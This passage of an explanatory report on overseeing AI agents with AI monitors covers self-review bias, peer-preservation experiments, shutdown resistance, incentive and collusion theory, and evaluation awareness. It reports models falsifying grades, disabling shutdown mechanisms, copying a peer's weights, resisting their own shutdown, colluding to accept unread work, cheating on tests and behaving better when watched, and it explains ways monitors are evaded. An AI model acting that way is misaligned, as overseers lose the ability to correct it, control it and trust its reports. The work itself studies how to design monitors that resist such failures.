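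The bias was largest when a model rated something it had itself just produced. It shrank greatly or vanished when the researchers inserted another model's patch into the conversation as if the monitor had written it. Telling a monitor in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Letting the model reason for longer did not consistently help. Khullar and colleagues compare the pattern to commitment bias in people, who often defend a decision because they have already made it, but they do not claim to know what causes it in a model.

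This can mislead anyone who tests monitors with prepared examples. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches that another model had written, it scored 0.99 even in the two formats that made the patches look like its own. A company that relied on this test would expect a nearly perfect monitor and get one that scored around 0.9 on its own work. Similarly, if a principal plants violations among real changes, as in the invented company earlier, and people or other models wrote those violations, a self-reviewing agent may catch them all and still approve its own mistakes.

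The company can easily remedy this by copying the record into a fresh conversation and asking for the rating there, which brought the score back to 0.99 in the correctness test. Developers are tempted to ask a follow-up question instead because it is simple to set up and avoids processing the whole record again. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so it's unclear how strong the bias is after hours of work, or when a model has done something seriously harmful without prompting from researchers.

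A fresh conversation may not remove a related bias, self-preference, in which a model favours its own output over alternatives. Khullar and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and this recognition was linked to a preference for it. Other studies they cite traced the preference to familiarity, since models gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, and found that it extends to the output of models in the same family. A separate copy of the worker's model would still find the worker's output familiar, even in a fresh conversation. Some self-preference is harmless, because a strong model that prefers its own answers may simply be right. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company.

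### Monitors that protect other agents

A monitor usually judges other agents, and its verdict may have consequences for them. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested what models do when an honest verdict would get another agent shut down. They found that all eight models sometimes protected the other agent without being told to. They call this peer-preservation.

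In each experiment, a model worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain. During its task, it found a record of its past dealings with a second agent, the peer. The record described 47 rounds of games that test trust and ended with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The task was unrelated to the games. In some versions, the model had to grade the peer's finances or its answers to test questions. Company policy was to shut down any agent with a poor grade, and the peer's results were always poor. In other versions, the model had to tidy up a server that stored the peer's weights and was about to be closed.

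The researchers looked for four kinds of misconduct: giving a better grade than the results deserved, switching off the shutdown mechanism, following the rules only when told that the company was watching, and copying the peer's weights to another server to save them. To avoid mistaking generous grading for protection of the peer, they also ran the grading test with a policy that did not mention shutdown, and counted only the extra inflation that appeared when the policy did mention it.

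The models behaved very differently. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro committed all four kinds of misconduct and copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. GPT-5.2 and three Chinese models, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, also showed significant rates of misconduct. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical, and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. All the models protected trusted peers more than untrusted ones, but gave some protection even to peers with the lowest trust score.

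The highest rates come from trials in which the model could reach the shutdown mechanism or the weights, so they don't measure how often a monitor falsifies its reports. A principal can keep both out of a monitor's reach. False grades are harder to prevent, because giving grades is the monitor's job. An open refusal like Claude Haiku's does much less harm than a false grade, because the principal learns that it has no verdict and can ask another monitor or a person.

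Models also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was involved. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials on average when it knew of a peer, and in 1 per cent when it didn't. Yang (2026), in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found the same pattern in a separate experiment. With a peer present, resistance to their own shutdown rose from 1 to 43 per cent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. In his setup, behaviour depended heavily on the model. Of the four he tested, which also included Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3, some overrode the shutdown, some refused on principle, and some complied fully.

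### Were the results an effect of the staging?

Critics have argued that these results reflect how the researchers set up the experiments. *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, a commentary that draws on reporting by Axios, describes the suspicion that the models recognised a simulation. The scenarios do read somewhat like stories. A model reads that another agent has been a loyal partner for weeks, then learns that this agent is about to be switched off. A model trained on a lot of fiction might continue the story in the obvious way, which would tell us little about how it would judge a worker in an ordinary company.

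The researchers accept part of this criticism. "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation," Potter replied. Kahn reports that the paper's possible explanations include role-play, imitation of patterns in training data, and an overly broad idea of harm picked up in safety training. Dawn Song, who led the research, said the practical implications are the same whatever the cause. That is true once a monitor has started to inflate grades, but less true when predicting whether monitors in ordinary use will start to, because a model that is playing a role may stop when the cues for the role are missing.

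The supplement to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes a series of controls that the team then ran. In some, the researchers removed the cues by replacing OpenBrain with the name of the company that had made the model, and the trust games with a record of idle conversations about weather, travel and astronomy. They also varied the peer's identity, for example by pairing a Gemini model with a Claude, Llama or invented agent. For the server tasks, they moved Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 from the simulated setup to tools that programmers use, with real servers to connect to. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the peer's weights there as well.

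Even this more realistic version had flaws that a careful agent could find. Real weights are enormous, so the researchers used a dummy file and disguised its size. In 16 runs the agent inspected the file and found that it was almost all zeros, and in two of these it discovered the disguise. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour. This suggests that the models' behaviour did not depend solely on believing that the scenario was real, or solely on believing that it was fake, but 16 runs are too few to settle it.

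Another objection is that the models may have moved the weights before the server closed only to protect a large, expensive-looking piece of company property. The original order to clear the server did not mention the weights, so the follow-up added explicit rules, such as a statement that the company no longer needed them or an order not to move any files. It also replaced the weights with a customer database, which the instructions likewise said nobody needed. The database was larger and more recent, so models that were only protecting valuable property should have saved it at least as often as the weights. The paper's full title states the team's conclusion that models resist the shutdown of others "in defiance of user instructions".

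Unclear instructions seem to explain some, but not all, of models' resistance to being shut down. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that resistance depended on how clearly and strongly the instruction to allow shutdown was worded. Yet even when explicitly told not to interfere with shutdown, some models did so in up to 97 per cent of trials. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, where a company would normally put a monitor's rules.

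Prompts can also push a model towards resistance. Kahn describes research by Google DeepMind in which models schemed to preserve themselves largely because their prompts stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Song told him that her team's prompts contained no such language, but they ended with a passage that told the model to make a coherent plan and said it could not ask for clarification and did not need permission. The passage does not mention the peer, but it encourages a model to act on its own judgement, so the follow-up includes a version without it.

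### Replications, newer models and human peers

*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) reports an independent team's retest of five of the eight models. In most scenarios, the models again protected trusted peers more than untrusted ones, but the rates were less stable. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7 per cent figure, differed by more than 20 points. The original researchers also got results that differed from their published ones when they reran that model with the same setup. They could not determine why, since Google can change the model behind its service without notice. A company that rents its monitor from a developer has the same problem, so a test of the monitor's leniency may be out of date within months.

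In the replication, larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally protected peers less, though not at every step up in size. More reasoning increased the copying of weights in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and had no consistent effect in the newer Kimi K3. When the Kimi models protected a peer, they usually acknowledged in their reasoning that this conflicted with their instructions, then justified going ahead. This makes it hard to attribute these cases to a simple misunderstanding. It also gives anyone who reads the monitor's reasoning, and not only its verdict, a good chance of noticing the protection.

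Safety training may change the form of the behaviour more than the amount. The team measured OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, at three stages of its training after the initial phase. Its rates for the four kinds of misconduct added up to 16.3 percentage points at the first stage and 15.1 at the last. But copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer that tested only for copying would have seen a large improvement. This is one small model, and larger ones may respond differently. None of these experiments cover GPT-6 Astra or the other newer models that Hall and Thompson tried as auditors.

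The most useful result for the design of monitors comes from a version that kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the AI agent with a human employee, who would lose their job if the model gave a low score. Across four models, the protection was about as strong as before. The behaviour therefore looks more like a manager's reluctance to write an honest review that will get a colleague fired than like loyalty among AI systems.

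If that is right, a principal can reduce this kind of leniency by not telling the monitor the consequences of its reports. Potter and colleagues measured inflated grades against a version of the task that did not mention shutdown, so the inflation they report is the effect of mentioning it. A monitor has less reason to be lenient if it reports only whether a worker switched off a test, without knowing the worker's history or what will happen to the worker. Another process can decide on the penalty. However, the monitor loses some useful context, because a worker's past violations help it judge an ambiguous case. A capable monitor may also guess what its reports are for. Withholding this information also does not address leniency in monitors that score better by letting things through.

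## What gives a monitor a reason to look and report

An accurate monitor is useless unless it looks closely and reports what it finds. Looking takes time and computing power, and a report may bring the monitor nothing. Economists have studied this problem for decades with police officers and auditors in mind. Their models assume each side does whatever benefits it most. An AI agent may not behave that way, but training pushes it towards whatever scores best, so the models are a reasonable place to start.

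### The inspection game

In the inspection game, a worker decides whether to break a rule while a monitor decides whether to look. The worker gains g by breaking the rule but loses F if caught. The monitor loses c by looking. If it looks, it detects a violation with probability d, and it gains B for each violation it catches. The table shows their average payoffs.

| | Monitor looks | Monitor doesn't look |
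|---|---|---|
| Worker breaks the rule | Worker: g − dF; monitor: dB − c | Worker: g; monitor: 0 |
| Worker complies | Worker: 0; monitor: −c | Worker: 0; monitor: 0 |

Suppose the expected penalty outweighs the gain (dF > g) and looking at a violation is worth the cost (dB > c). Then no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the monitor always looks, the worker complies, so the monitor has no reason to look and stops. The worker then starts breaking the rule, which makes looking worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain from changing.

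Let q be the share of tasks the monitor looks at. Breaking the rule earns the worker g − qdF on average and complying earns 0, so the worker is indifferent when q = g/(dF). Let p be the share of tasks in which the worker breaks the rule. Looking earns the monitor pdB − c on average and not looking earns 0, so the monitor is indifferent when p = c/(dB). With g = 1, F = 10, d = 0.8, c = 0.1 and B = 5, the monitor looks at 12.5 per cent of tasks and the worker breaks the rule in 2.5 per cent of tasks.

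If the penalty F rises from 10 to 100, the inspection rate falls to 1.25 per cent, but violations stay at 2.5 per cent because F does not appear in the formula for p. In 1,000 tasks there are still 25 violations, and the monitor catches 0.25 of them on average instead of 2.5. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. To reduce violations, the principal has to change the monitor's payoffs. Doubling B or halving c cuts violations to 1.25 per cent. They never reach zero, though, because a monitor rewarded only for catches stops inspecting when there is nothing to catch.

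The principal can avoid the paradox by committing to an inspection rate in advance, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call leadership in *Inspection games*. If the monitor is certain to look at 13 per cent of tasks, the worker's average penalty for a violation is 0.13 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.04 and its gain is only 1, so it complies every time. The monitor then spends effort on looking but never catches a violation, so something other than the reward for catches has to keep it at work. For AI agents, the harness can help by picking tasks at random and putting the records in front of the monitor, but it can't make the monitor read them carefully.

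### Experiments with people and language models

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox on 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. Some could steal money from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. When the fine for theft rose from 6 points to 25, the theory predicted that inspection would fall from 83 to 20 per cent and that theft would stay at 50 per cent. Inspection fell less than predicted, and theft fell too. In a later experiment, reported in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) raised the inspectors' rewards instead. Theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspections rose, which the theory does not predict. People evidently respond to their own payoffs more directly than the theory predicts. Harsher penalties may therefore deter some misconduct but also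 make monitors less watchful.

Language models can also stop looking for problems. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small coding model together, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug in the program or stayed silent. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor was silent 99.7 per cent of the time by a little over halfway through training.

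Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the inspection game, in which the auditor had less to gain from looking as correct programs became more common. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60 per cent of the solver's answers to new problems were still wrong at the end of training. The reward table suggests a simpler cause: the auditor could never lose points by staying silent. Silence earned 0.05 points if the program was correct and 0 if it was faulty. The auditor gained 1 point for a real catch, but lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable test.

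When another program kept switching between eight reward tables, depending on how well the pair performed, wrong programs fell from 62 to 29 per cent of all answers, largely because the solver learned to decline problems it would have got wrong. Agarwal and colleagues did only one training run of each kind. Such a pair may also keep circling the equilibrium rates without settling on them.

### Why the obvious payments fail

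The inspection game assumes that the principal can tell a real catch from a false alarm, but often only the monitor can. The economist David Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a way to pay a monitor in that situation. An earlier working paper, Rahman (2010), introduces the problem with the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. She has no time to check his count.

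If Ann pays Bob a bonus for each mismatch he reports, he can report one every night without counting. If she pays the bonus for reporting no mismatch, he can report that without counting too. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count. Earlier economists had recommended flat pay because they assumed that observing took no effort. Rahman points out that their solution fails if observing takes any effort.

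AI monitors can learn to raise false alarms too, as Rosu and Wang's auditor did when it manufactured alarming findings. Rewarding monitors only for catches would make this worse. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones, so a developer who chose the model with the most catches would tend to choose one that invents bugs.

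### Rahman's contract

Rahman's solution is to test Bob covertly and make his pay depend on the result. Ann sometimes takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

With a worker in place of the till, and a 90 per cent chance of an instruction to work properly, the contract runs as follows:

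1. The principal secretly tells the worker either to follow the rules (90 per cent of the time) or to break one (10 per cent).
2. The worker does so, and the monitor does not learn what the instruction was.
3. The monitor looks, or doesn't, and reports "clean" or "violation".
4. The principal pays the monitor only if the report matches the instruction. A correct "clean" earns 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and a correct "violation" earns 1/0.1, or 10.

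Rahman sets the cost of looking at 1. A monitor that looks and tells the truth earns 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting the cost of looking. A monitor that always reports "clean" without looking earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, and one that always reports "violation" earns 0.1 × 10 = 1. All three strategies net the same amount, so guessing has no advantage, and slightly higher payments make looking strictly better. The table compares these payments with the ones that fail.

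| Payment to the monitor | Looks and tells the truth | Always "clean", never looks | Always "violation", never looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for any report | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 for each alarm | −0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| Rahman's contract | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rahman's contract, payments 10 per cent higher | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These figures are for a monitor that never makes mistakes. A monitor that detects 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean tasks earns 0.95 + 0.8 = 1.75 from looking instead of 2, and 1.75 is too little to justify the effort. The principal then has to raise both payments by at least a third. Less accurate monitors need larger payments because their honest reports match the instruction less often.

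The contract pays nothing for reporting a violation that the worker committed against instructions. Such violations never happen in Rahman's model, because the worker's pay also depends on the monitor's report and obeying is the worker's best choice. A real worker may be less obedient. If it breaks a rule in 2.5 per cent of the tasks in which it should have complied, then out of every 12.25 violations, 10 are planted and 2.25 are real. A monitor that sees a violation can expect to earn about 8.2 by reporting it and 0.2 by calling the work clean. Since the monitor can't tell real violations from planted ones, it reports the real ones too.

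The contract also avoids an endless chain of monitors. A second monitor would need its own reason to look, but Rahman's principal can check the first one itself because it already knows what the monitor should report when it runs a test. The monitor might still find a shortcut that replaces careful checking. If the shortcut would change its reports in some situation, the principal can set up that situation and expose it. Otherwise, the shortcut detects misconduct as well as careful checking does, and the principal loses nothing. The monitor could then look for a shortcut to the shortcut, but it has a finite number of options, so this must end. As in Hurwicz's examples, the arrangement still depends on one party, here a principal that keeps its tests secret and pays what it promised.

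Versions of this contract are common. Rahman mentions airport security staff, whose X-ray screens sometimes show images of bombs that are not in the luggage, and police officers who find "lost" wallets full of marked money. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixed images of known quality into those it asked people to rate.

One weakness is that rarer tests require larger payments. If the principal plants a violation in 1 per cent of tasks instead of 10, correctly reporting "violation" has to earn 100, and at 0.1 per cent it has to earn 1,000. Frequent tests allow smaller payments but waste more of the worker's time. To avoid this waste, Rahman suggests having the worker do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of its socks. Spotting such a marker would prove that an AI monitor had looked, but not that it could recognise a violation.

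A more serious weakness is that the worker can tell the monitor what the instruction was. The monitor then collects its full 2 without looking, and vouches for work the worker never did. Both gain, even without side payments. Rahman acknowledges this but notes that keeping quiet is also an equilibrium, since neither has to act on what the other says. That is not very reassuring, because OpenAI's agents set up their own message board in July's evaluation. Ann's version is safer because she takes the money herself. A company could likewise insert a faulty change under the worker's name. The worker would then have no secret instruction to pass on, though it could still tell the monitor which changes were its own.

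### Monitors that workers can punish

In Rahman's model, the worker can't retaliate against the monitor. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, studied what happens when the worker can. In their model, the worker doesn't see the monitor's report, only whether the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes after every accusation and at no other time, an intervention proves that the monitor accused the worker. The worker can then threaten to retaliate severely after any intervention. Retaliating would harm the worker too, but the threat silences the monitor, so the principal never intervenes and the worker never has to carry it out.

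The remedy is to intervene after some clean reports as well, so that the monitor can plausibly deny having accused anyone. This also makes the worker's threat harder to maintain, because the worker will sometimes have to carry it out against a monitor that made no accusation.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate this with an example in which a worker gains 5 from misconduct and, if guilty, loses 10 when the principal intervenes. Their formulas imply that the principal should intervene after 50 per cent of accusations and about 5 per cent of clean reports. A guilty worker that lets the monitor speak loses 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average, which cancels its gain. To silence the monitor, the worker would have to make a threat that it would lose about 87 by carrying out. Because 5 per cent of clean reports still lead to an intervention, it would then lose about 0.05 × (10 + 87) on average, which also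 roughly cancels its gain.

Deniability depends on the ratio between the rates of intervention after accusations and after clean reports, which is about ten to one here. If the principal acted on every accusation instead of half of them, it would have to intervene after about 10 per cent of clean reports to keep that ratio, and most of those interventions would be wasted on honest workers.

An episode in British accounting fits the theory. Until 2004, the regulator that checks company accounts investigated only when it received a credible complaint, and it received about 4 a year. It then began investigating many companies every year regardless of complaints. From 2005 to 2011 it received about 50 complaints a year, according to Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2013), in *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, an earlier version of the paper. They suggest that companies' own auditors felt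 safer complaining once an investigation no longer revealed that someone had complained. They call this only an anecdote, because accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time.

A low number of reports may therefore mean either that workers behave or that monitors are afraid to report. In the general version of the model, any amount of misconduct could produce the number of reports seen under a single policy. The principal can learn more by raising both intervention rates in proportion, for example from 25 and 2.5 per cent to 50 and 5 per cent. This leaves deniability unchanged, so if a worker's monitor reports differently, the worker's conduct must have changed.

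A worker agent could retaliate if, for example, it had permission to edit the monitor's instructions or if its ratings helped decide which monitor the company kept. The simplest remedy is to remove those powers. Chassang and Padró i Miquel had in mind institutions like the World Bank, which can't fully protect their informants from local officials, whereas a company controls what its agents can do. If some way to retaliate remains, a monitor that blocks actions before they happen is the most exposed because each block immediately reveals its verdict. The harness could make those verdicts harder to infer by also holding a few approved actions for a routine check.

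Applying the theory has risks. If interventions hurt honest workers, intervening more often can reduce the advantage of being honest. Deniability also protects a monitor that makes false accusations, so the principal still has to check whether its accusations are true.

### What counts as payment for an AI monitor

For an AI monitor, the closest thing to a wage is the reward it earns in training, but the difference between them matters for Rahman's large payments. The method Agarwal and colleagues used has the model answer the same case eight times and rescales the rewards within that group, so multiplying every reward for planted violations by ten would probably change very little. The principal doesn't need rare tests with enormous payments anyway, because it can plant as many violations as it likes in training, where no real work is lost. But careful habits from training may not survive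 in ordinary use, where violations are rare.

Continued use can also act as a reward. If a company keeps the versions of a monitor that score well on covert tests and drops the rest, the surviving versions will tend to be careful, even if none of them has information about the policy. The company in the earlier example used the same mechanism when it kept whichever version produced the fewest dismissed alerts, but its choice favored versions that stayed silent.

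Telling a monitor about an incentive seems to do much less than building the incentive into its task. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that incentives stated only in a prompt appeared to have no effect on models' behaviour, unlike penalties built into the task. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which designs penalties for agents in online marketplaces, notes that language models react to wording and don't reliably choose the best response, so a rule that would deter a perfectly rational cheat may not affect them.

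The threat of an audit also has a weak effect, at least on workers. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models small programming tasks in which one of the tests contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. Half the time, the instructions warned that a human auditor would review every file change. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97 per cent of tasks without the warning and 75 per cent with it. The warning made almost no difference to DeepSeek and Qwen models, and two Claude models never cheated at all. Across all the models, the effect was not statistically significant after Ozer and Nti corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. Threatening the models with shutdown had no reliable effect either.

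Adding one sentence stating that the specification took priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 further trials. This was an exploratory test on simple tasks, but it suggests that some apparent dishonesty comes from unclear priorities. A monitor in use, whose weights no longer change, may receive no reward for looking. Its reasons to look come from its earlier training and its instructions. Those instructions can easily include a precise duty to report, which the agents in July apparently lacked.

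A principal can also see some of what a monitor did, whereas Ann can't see whether Bob counted the money. The harness can record which files the monitor opened and which commands it ran. If the monitor reports "clean" without opening the changed file, the principal knows it didn't look. A monitor can open a file without reading it carefully, though, so the principal still needs tests with known answers.

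### When the monitor recognises the test

Covert tests depend on the monitor not knowing which cases are tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. The models read 746 records from both sources, much as a monitor reads a worker's log, and answered questions about where each came from. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the same kind of measure as in the patch-rating experiment, where guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

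A well-made covert test should be harder to recognise than the tests in this study. Most of the study's test records came from standard benchmarks, which look different from everyday work, and the researchers asked the models directly, which they treat as giving an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. However, today's best models are newer than any in the study and may well be better at recognising tests. Every model tested on this point, whichever company made it, judged records written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. A planted case written by a different model from the worker might therefore stand out by its style, so the principal should have the worker's own model write it.

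Some suspicion is probably unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that models can reasonably suspect a test when a situation rarely occurs in real use. Serious violations in a company's log are rare in this way. If 1 per cent of tasks contain a planted violation and 0.1 per cent a real one, a monitor that took every violation for a test would be right ten times out of eleven.

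Under Rahman's contract, this suspicion does no harm, because a monitor that thinks it is being tested has a reason to report. If 10 per cent of tasks contain planted violations, calling a violation clean earns more than reporting it only when the monitor is more than 90 per cent sure that the violation is real. At 1 per cent, it has to be more than 99 per cent sure. A monitor that is moderately good at spotting tests won't often be that confident. But if a monitor can identify the real violations, the contract pays it to hide them, since reporting one earns nothing and calling it clean earns 1.11. The principal can fix this by investigating flags and also paying for the real violations it confirms.

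*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on how much models act on such suspicions. In some experiments, models behaved better when they believed they were being tested. In others, some models behaved better and some worse, and one experiment found at most a small effect on the answers of several open models. Models may also behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, without mentioning a test in their reasoning, so a principal can't rule out the problem by searching a monitor's reasoning for the word "test". These experiments mostly concern models doing tasks, so they offer little direct evidence on whether monitors read more carefully when they suspect a test.

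Covert tests also cover only the kinds of misconduct that someone thought to plant. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a Gemini monitor caught all ten planted examples of two known tricks and raised no false alarms on ten honest records. It missed all five examples of an unfamiliar trick, in which the worker padded its record with orders from another batch. It usually described the extra work accurately but classified it as an incomplete task. One version of its instructions defined cheating as only the two known tricks, but the monitor missed the new trick under every version.

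In a later test, a smaller monitor flagged all 25 examples of the new trick and none of the 25 honest records. But in every explanation, it wrongly claimed that the worker had removed required orders. Under Rahman's contract, this monitor would have received the full reward, because the reward depends only on whether the verdict matches, regardless of the reasons for it.

Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge, who may be a person, review every flagged case and a random share of the unflagged ones. The random choice comes after the monitor's verdict, so the monitor can't recognise a check in advance. Like the random sample in the invented company, this review can also turn up unfamiliar tricks, provided the judge notices them. In a company where workers might retaliate, random reviews would also protect the monitor, as the British regulator's investigations may have protected auditors.

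Random review, however, gives a monitor only a weak reason to look. In the inspection game, violations occur in 2.5 per cent of tasks, a monitor that looks detects 80 per cent of them, and looking takes effort equivalent to a penalty of 0.1. If the judge reviews 5 per cent of unflagged tasks, the probability that looking at a task saves the monitor from an exposed miss is 0.025 × 0.8 × 0.05, or one in 1,000. The penalty for an exposed miss would then have to be 100 to make looking worthwhile. If the principal instead plants violations in 1 per cent of tasks, a penalty of 12.5 is enough. If real violations became ten times rarer, the penalty under random review would have to rise to 1,000, but the penalty for missing a planted violation could stay at 12.5.

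## Collusion between monitors and the agents they check

A worker that can punish a monitor can often reward it too. In the models so far, only the principal paid the monitor. If the worker can also pay it, the monitor may earn more by staying silent than by reporting honestly. Tirole analysed this problem for a principal, a supervisor and a worker in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986), and later economists extended his analysis.

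### The price of silence

In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes parts and a production engineer inspects a sample of them for faults. The principal sees only that the parts arrive. If the principal can see every payment, a flat wage keeps the engineer honest because he gains nothing by lying, and the principal can cut the worker's pay for each fault the engineer reports. (Tirole assumes that inspecting takes no effort, so Rahman's objection to flat pay doesn't arise.) But if the worker can pay the engineer secretly, it is in the engineer's interest to report few faults whatever he finds and split the money this saves the worker. His reports then contain no information, and the principal would be better off not hiring him.

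Colluding parties rarely pay each other in cash, because cash leaves evidence, so they trade favours instead. Tirole mentions workers who don't strike or complain when their foreman is lenient, and defence contractors who hire the officials they have dealt with. A worker agent might give a monitor some of its computing budget, a good rating, or help with a task that counts towards the monitor's score.

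A simplified condition gives the reward the principal must offer for a report. It takes the cost of arranging a side payment as given, as Tirole's *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations* (1992) did, according to *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004). A worker that loses F when the monitor reports it will give up anything less than F to prevent the report. Only a share k of what it gives up reaches the monitor, because hidden favours are clumsy and waste some of their value. The monitor can therefore get at most kF for its silence, so the principal must offer at least kF for a report.

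If the penalty F is 10 and a share k = 0.6 of any favour's value reaches the monitor, the reward for reporting has to be at least 6. With a reward of 5, the worker could give up 9 in favours, of which 5.4 would reach the monitor, and both would be better off than after a report. Harsher penalties make the problem worse, since a penalty of 50 would require a reward of 30. Making favours harder to pass on helps a lot, because if k fell to 0.1, a reward of 1 would be enough for the original penalty. The principal should give this reward only for violations it can confirm, so that it doesn't encourage false alarms.

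A worker can also pay its monitor in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from paying a supervisor to misreport what it found. Suppose the worker breaks a rule in one task out of 20, and looking at a task costs the monitor 0.1 and always reveals a violation. A deal that covers 20 tasks saves the worker one penalty of 10, of which up to 6 can reach the monitor, as before. The monitor also saves 20 × 0.1 = 2 by not looking, so the reward needed to prevent the deal rises to 8. If the worker broke a rule in only one task out of 100, the monitor would save 10 by not looking, and the reward would have to be 16. The less often a worker misbehaves, the larger the reward the principal must offer to keep the monitor looking.

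### Favours over a long relationship

No court will enforce a secret deal, so the monitor could take a favour and report the worker anyway, or the worker could break its promise once the danger of being reported had passed. Tirole points to repeated dealing as a common solution, because each side then has future favours to lose.

Suppose the worker does the monitor a favour worth v in every round as long as the monitor stays silent. Reporting would bring the monitor a one-time gain of D and end the favours. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the monitor puts on the next round compared with the present one. The future favours are then worth δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ). The monitor does at least as well by staying silent if this sum is at least D, which is equivalent to δ ≥ D/(D + v).

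If the monitor gains D = 3 from reporting and each favour from the worker is worth v = 1, the threshold for δ is 0.75. δ can be read as the chance that the two agents will work together for another round. At 0.75, they can expect three more rounds on average, so the favours still to come are worth 3, the same as the gain from reporting. At 0.95, the average is 19 more rounds, so the principal would have to offer the monitor more than 19 to report, while the worker only has to provide one favour worth 1 each round to keep it silent.

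Tirole concluded that organisations may want to keep some working relationships short, even though long ones usually improve information and trust. He also explained why a supervisor tends to side with the worker rather than the principal. The worker knows what they did, so they can tell at once whether the supervisor covered for them, while the principal may need years of results to tell whether the supervisor was loyal.

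Both conditions assume that the monitor weighs what it stands to gain, and the second also requires memory. A worker with no record of its previous task can't withhold a favour from a monitor that reported it. But agents with a long memory can end up approving each other's work even when neither has offered anything.

### Collusion without an offer

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents that each complete a task and then check the other's work, ten times in a row. An agent may accept the other's work only after reading the complete log of that work. But the logs run to thousands of characters and each agent can send only about a thousand, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything. The agent then learns whether the work was correct, and the pair earns 10 points if the verdict matched the result. Because about 87 per cent of the work is correct, accepting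 it unread earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3.

In one example, an agent rejected the other's work, learned that this was wrong, and eventually wrote itself a note not to reject work automatically when the log was missing. It accepted in the fourth round, and its partner had learned the same lesson. In pairs built on the model Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted unread work in 65 per cent of rounds. Even without any bribery, the scoring rewarded them for breaking the rule, much as the invented company's choice of monitors rewarded silence.

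Penalising the agents for accepting faulty work would be an unreliable fix. Luo and colleagues calculate that, if a right or wrong verdict is otherwise worth one point, the extra penalty would have to exceed 11 points at this level of accuracy and rise without limit as the workers improved. They instead trained the model with a reward for requiring evidence. Without the log, agents lost a point for accepting work and nothing for rejecting it. With the log, they earned a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. Collusion fell from 65 per cent of rounds to 1 per cent, with no detectable change in how well the agents did their own tasks. The trained agents still accepted work as often as before when the log was available, and they continued to require it when paired with an untrained partner.

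### A bribery game with AI leaders

Few experiments give workers an explicit way to pay the agent that can punish them. The largest so far is in *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), which ran 4,320 games with five AI players each. All five players in a game used the same model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5.

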